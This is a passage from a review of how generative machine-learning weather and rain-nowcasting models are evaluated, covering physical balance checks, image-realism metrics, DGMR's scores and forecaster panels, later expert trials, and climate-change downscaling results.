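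where g is gravity and f depends on latitude. At 45°, f is 0.000103 per second. If the 500 hPa surface drops by 60 m over 500 km, the balanced wind is about 11 metres per second. A member with a broad, straight current of 30 metres per second there would be suspicious.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) measures the imbalance as

√(average of |v − v_g|² / average of |v|²)

over the middle latitudes, where v is the forecast wind. Another check uses *hydrostatic balance*, which links temperature to the vertical distance between pressure surfaces. If the air between 1,000 and 500 hPa has an average temperature of 260 K, the two surfaces should be about 5,270 m apart. *VistaCast* (2026), which describes a global ensemble model, applies geostrophic, hydrostatic and spectral checks to individual members.

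In these checks, a forecast should match the imbalance of the real atmosphere, which is not zero. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) compared several global models with ERA5. NeuralGCM, which combines a physics solver with neural networks, had a smaller geostrophic imbalance than ERA5, and the hydrostatic errors of the machine-learning models fell below ERA5's as the forecasts went on. Smoothing could produce these results, so they don't prove that the models' physics is better. By contrast, FuXi, a neural network, had a growing mismatch between wind and pressure.

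The choice of reference can also mislead. In the same study, two machine-learning models seemed to beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast on thermodynamic stability when ERA5 was the reference. But the ECMWF forecast did better than both when measured against the analysis it started from.

Averages can hide faults here too. *Learning more physically realistic dynamics in machine-learning based weather forecasting* (2025) tracked geostrophic imbalance through 30-day forecasts from two models. Both were generally close to balance, but the imbalance fluctuated more in the less constrained model. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) looked for air with more water vapour than it can normally hold at its temperature. At 500 hPa, such air made up at most 1.3% of the forecasts, against 0.1% in ERA5. But that figure pools all members, places and lead times, so if one member in 50 had the fault at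 half its points, it would add only one percentage point.

Checks that need wind or pressure can't be applied to a GAN that predicts only rain. The total rain on a radar map isn't conserved either, because showers grow and decay. Some models also compute motion, which can be compared with measured wind as a partial substitute. *Nowcast3D for effective precipitation nowcasting* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared the motion inside its model with measurements from wind-profiling radars. The two agreed well three hours ahead during a deadly storm in Beijing in July 2025. However, that motion comes from the model's physics component, and a separate diffusion model then generates the members, so the rain in them could still move differently.

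### Invented features

Researchers often call a false detail in a generated map a *hallucination*. The word is clear for a system that answers factual questions, but less so for an ensemble member. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) argues that a member represents one way the weather might be, rather than what will happen, but must be consistent with physics. By that standard, a shower that never fell is not a hallucination if it was physically possible.

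Examining one member can reveal an impossible feature, such as a storm that appears at full strength within five minutes, but not a possible feature that appears too often. Suppose new storms form within an hour in 5% of dry areas, but in 15% of a model's forecasts for such areas. About two thirds of the predicted storms would be surplus, but nobody could tell which ones, because each would look normal and might even be correct. The excess would be obvious over 1,000 independent areas, where the observed frequency would have a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points.

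Sun and colleagues write that GANs are prone to "fake echoes" that are unacceptable for operational use, but they cite earlier work for this and do not count such echoes themselves. When their rectified-flow model differed from the radar in a squall line, they attributed most of the differences to errors in timing and position rather than to invented structures. They may be right, but a map of differences is not enough to establish this.

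To find out where a feature comes from, a tester can keep the radar input fixed and change the noise. A shower that appears in 19 of 20 members comes mainly from the input and the network's training, while one that appears in a single member depends on the noise. This test doesn't show whether either shower is realistic.

*Physics-Guided Dual Decoding and Spectral Supervision for Global 3D Hydrometeor Prediction* (2026) examines which inputs contributed to the extremes that its model of cloud and precipitation particles predicted for Hurricane Ian. It multiplies each input's departure from its average by the output's sensitivity to that input. It is reassuring if the contributing inputs are sensible, but a network can use the right inputs and still add the wrong detail.

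### What image-realism measures add

Spectra and intensity counts miss many visible faults, such as blocky edges. The *Fréchet distance*, which compares the image-recognition features of real and generated maps, can detect some of them. For a single feature, it is

(difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

The full version also compares how features vary together. It can detect unnatural textures that nobody defined in advance. However, most image-recognition networks were trained on photographs, so their features may not capture what matters in a rain map.

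The distance can also be zero when the generated distribution is wrong. Suppose a feature has the value 3 in half of the real maps and 7 in the other half. If the generated values follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance is zero, although most of them lie between 3 and 7, where there are no real values. Exchanging forecasts between events doesn't change the distance, so the distance can't be used to test whether a map follows from its event's past. The conditional version, which Bendel's team used for MRI, addresses this. Both versions describe large sets of images and can't be used to judge one member.

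LPIPS, the feature distance mentioned in the section on spread, can compare one forecast with one observation, as Chen and colleagues did. But a plausible storm that differs from the one that occurred can score poorly, so the result mixes realism with accuracy.

### DGMR's scores

DGMR's developers tested it on British radar data from 2019, which they had kept out of training. They compared it with PySTEPS, the U-Net and an attention-based network that predicts separate probabilities for each grid cell. All three neural networks had a higher CSI than PySTEPS, and their scores were similar in the Scottish case. DGMR's advantage over PySTEPS was significant at every rain threshold.

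The spectra of DGMR and PySTEPS matched the radar's, while at 90 minutes the attention model had an effective resolution of 16 km and the U-Net had 32 km. When the attention model drew values at random instead of using the most likely ones, its maps gained fine-scale noise because it drew each cell separately.

Drawing each cell separately also made the attention model fall behind on the pooled CRPS, as described in the section on scores for whole maps. DGMR and PySTEPS both did well over larger areas, and DGMR was better on the maxima.

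Two further experiments show that a model can score well on accuracy and poorly on realism, or the reverse. When Ravuri and colleagues trained the generator with only the error penalty and no discriminators, it had the best CSI of all the versions, but its CRPS and spectrum were much worse. The Met Office's physics-based model had a realistic spectrum but a poor CSI and CRPS at these short lead times.

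DGMR's main weakness was spread. The preprint reports that its members were underdispersed compared with those of PySTEPS. The published version adds a correction that doubles the standard deviation of the noise and multiplies each member's entire radar input by a random factor with mean 1. Ravuri and colleagues found that this made DGMR's rank histogram and reliability diagrams at least as good as those of the other methods.

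The correction improves calibration but may make individual members less plausible. The published settings put the factor below 0.5 in 11% of members and above 1.5 in 13%. A member that starts from half the observed rain could show a sudden drop between the last radar map and the first forecast map. Checking the members for such jumps would show whether this happens.

Sharp models can still score worse than smooth ones on probability scores. *ForeSay* (2026), a study of radar nowcasting, found that some smooth models had a good CRPS and fractions skill score but missed nearly all the heavy rain, with a CSI as low as 0.009. It attributes this to the double penalty for displaced showers. The double penalty explains the result for single maps, but a large ensemble drawn from the true distribution would have the best expected CRPS, so if a smooth model beats a sharp one on CRPS, the sharp model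 probably has too few members or the wrong probabilities.

### The forecaster panel

In the best-known evaluation of DGMR, 56 meteorologists at the Met Office's operations centre each ranked forecasts from DGMR, PySTEPS and the attention model for 20 events, ten with medium rain and ten with heavy rain. For each event, they saw the radar map at the start, one forecast from each model at 30, 60 and 90 minutes, and the radar maps of what happened. The models were unnamed and in random order. The meteorologists were told to base their preferences on accuracy and value.

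DGMR ranked first in 89% of the medium-rain judgements and 90% of the heavy-rain judgements. The published 95% interval for medium rain, 86% to 92%, is about as wide as 560 independent judgements would produce. Judgements by the same person may be alike, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, but not nearly enough to change the result. All 56 judges also assessed three difficult cases chosen by the chief meteorologist. DGMR received 93% of first places for the Scottish showers and 73% for each of the other two cases, a band of intense rain and a low-pressure system.

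The panel provides strong evidence that forecasters found DGMR's displayed maps more useful than the alternatives. It also revealed a difference that the CSI had not shown. In interviews with ten of the participants, forecasters described PySTEPS as too intense and the attention model as "too bland". Those who had sometimes preferred another model said that heavy rain faded by 90 minutes in DGMR's forecasts and that DGMR predicted isolated showers poorly.

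The panel did not test plausibility separately, because the forecasters could see the outcome and had to judge accuracy too. Ravuri and colleagues say that visual realism did not sway the forecasters, citing interviews that showed deliberate judgements about location, extent, motion and intensity. But people can't always tell what influenced them, and the forecasters could still see each model's distinctive look even though the names were hidden. The attention model also appeared in its smooth form, which showed the most likely value at each point, and the U-Net was not ranked.

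The panel also did not test DGMR's probabilities, because each forecaster saw only one member per event. A collapsed generator that could produce only that one map for each event would have received the same votes. The evidence on probabilities comes from the CRPS, the calibration tests and an analysis of economic value, in which 20-member DGMR ensembles did better than the other methods.

In a direct test of plausibility, forecasters would see the observed past followed by two unlabeled continuations, one real and one generated, and try to pick the real one. If they were right about half the time, they could not tell the two apart. Showing them several ensemble members at once would also let them judge whether the ensemble covers the outcomes they consider possible.

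### Later expert trials

Zhang and colleagues followed the Met Office's procedure to evaluate NowcastNet. The China Meteorological Administration publicly invited senior forecasters to take part, and 62 did. They came from the national centre and 23 provincial observatories. Each judged forecasts of 15 randomly chosen extreme events on a website that hid the models' names. The forecasters ranked NowcastNet above DGMR, PySTEPS and PredRNN in 71% of cases.

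In the two case studies described above, NowcastNet also had a higher CSI for heavy rain and more power in its spectrum than the other models. More power is an improvement only up to the observed amount, but the other models fell short of it. A later study, *Hybrid physics-AI outperforms numerical weather prediction for extreme precipitation nowcasting* (2024), tested NowcastNet on 30 heavy-rain events in the area served by the Tennessee Valley Authority. NowcastNet did better than physics-based forecasts, though the maps showed too much rain in some places and too little in others.

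Chen and colleagues ran a larger blind trial of Nowcast3D with 160 meteorologists from 30 Chinese provinces and municipalities. In assessments made after the event, the meteorologists preferred Nowcast3D in 57% of cases and the next-best model in 27%.

First place shows only that a model was the best of those on the screen, so the percentages from these trials can't be compared directly. By chance, a model would come first a third of the time against two rivals and a quarter of the time against three, and the rivals have also improved.

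StormScope's trial used absolute ratings instead. Forecasters at a five-week American test of experimental storm forecasts gave StormScope a median score of 8 out of 10 over 111 evaluations. They clearly preferred it to WoFSCast, a neural network that imitates a physics-based storm model. Ratings like these can be tracked over several years, but they depend on what forecasters expect at the time.

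### Realistic maps under a warming climate

In the New Zealand study, Rampal and colleagues tested whether realistic daily maps also give the right long-term changes. They used simulations driven by four global climate models that they had kept out of training. They compared the change in rainfall on each year's wettest day by the end of the century with the change in the regional climate model. The table gives results for six of the eight networks. The first two columns are for the historical period, and the last two are in percentage points.

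| Model | Spectrum error (dB) | Intensity error (dB) | Average error in the change | Average bias in the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 4.90 | 1.11 | 9.0 | −6.0 |
| ResGAN-v1 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| ResGAN-v2 | 2.42 | 0.27 | 8.4 | −6.9 |
| Diffusion, correcting a smooth map | 0.65 | 1.48 | 8.7 | −5.3 |
| Flow matching, normal noise | 5.01 | 2.54 | 8.2 | −6.8 |
| Flow matching, heavy-tailed noise | 0.68 | 0.74 | 6.2 | −1.7 |

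The diffusion model had the most realistic spectrum and ResGAN-v2 the most realistic intensities, but both underestimated the change in extreme rain about as badly as the conventional network. Only ResGAN-v1, discussed in the section on mode collapse, and the flow model with heavy-tailed noise came close to the right change. Heavy-tailed noise produces very large values more often than normally distributed noise does.

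Tests of single maps can't reveal this fault. Suppose warming should raise rainfall on the wettest day from 100 to 120 mm, but a model raises it only to 113 mm. Each amount is believable for one day. The error is in how the frequency of heavy rain responds to warming, and a tester can find it only by comparing decades of output from different climates.

A model can also get the change in extreme rain right and still produce unrealistic storms. Rampal and colleagues examined a simulated former tropical cyclone with spiral rain bands and a peak of 282 mm in a day. Both GANs added fine detail but missed the spiral structure, while the diffusion and flow models broadly reproduced it. ResGAN-v1 did not produce a recognisable cyclone, although it had one of the best spectra in the study and no average bias in the change of extreme rain. This was only one storm, and Rampal and colleagues note that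 GANs had done well in earlier studies of fronts.
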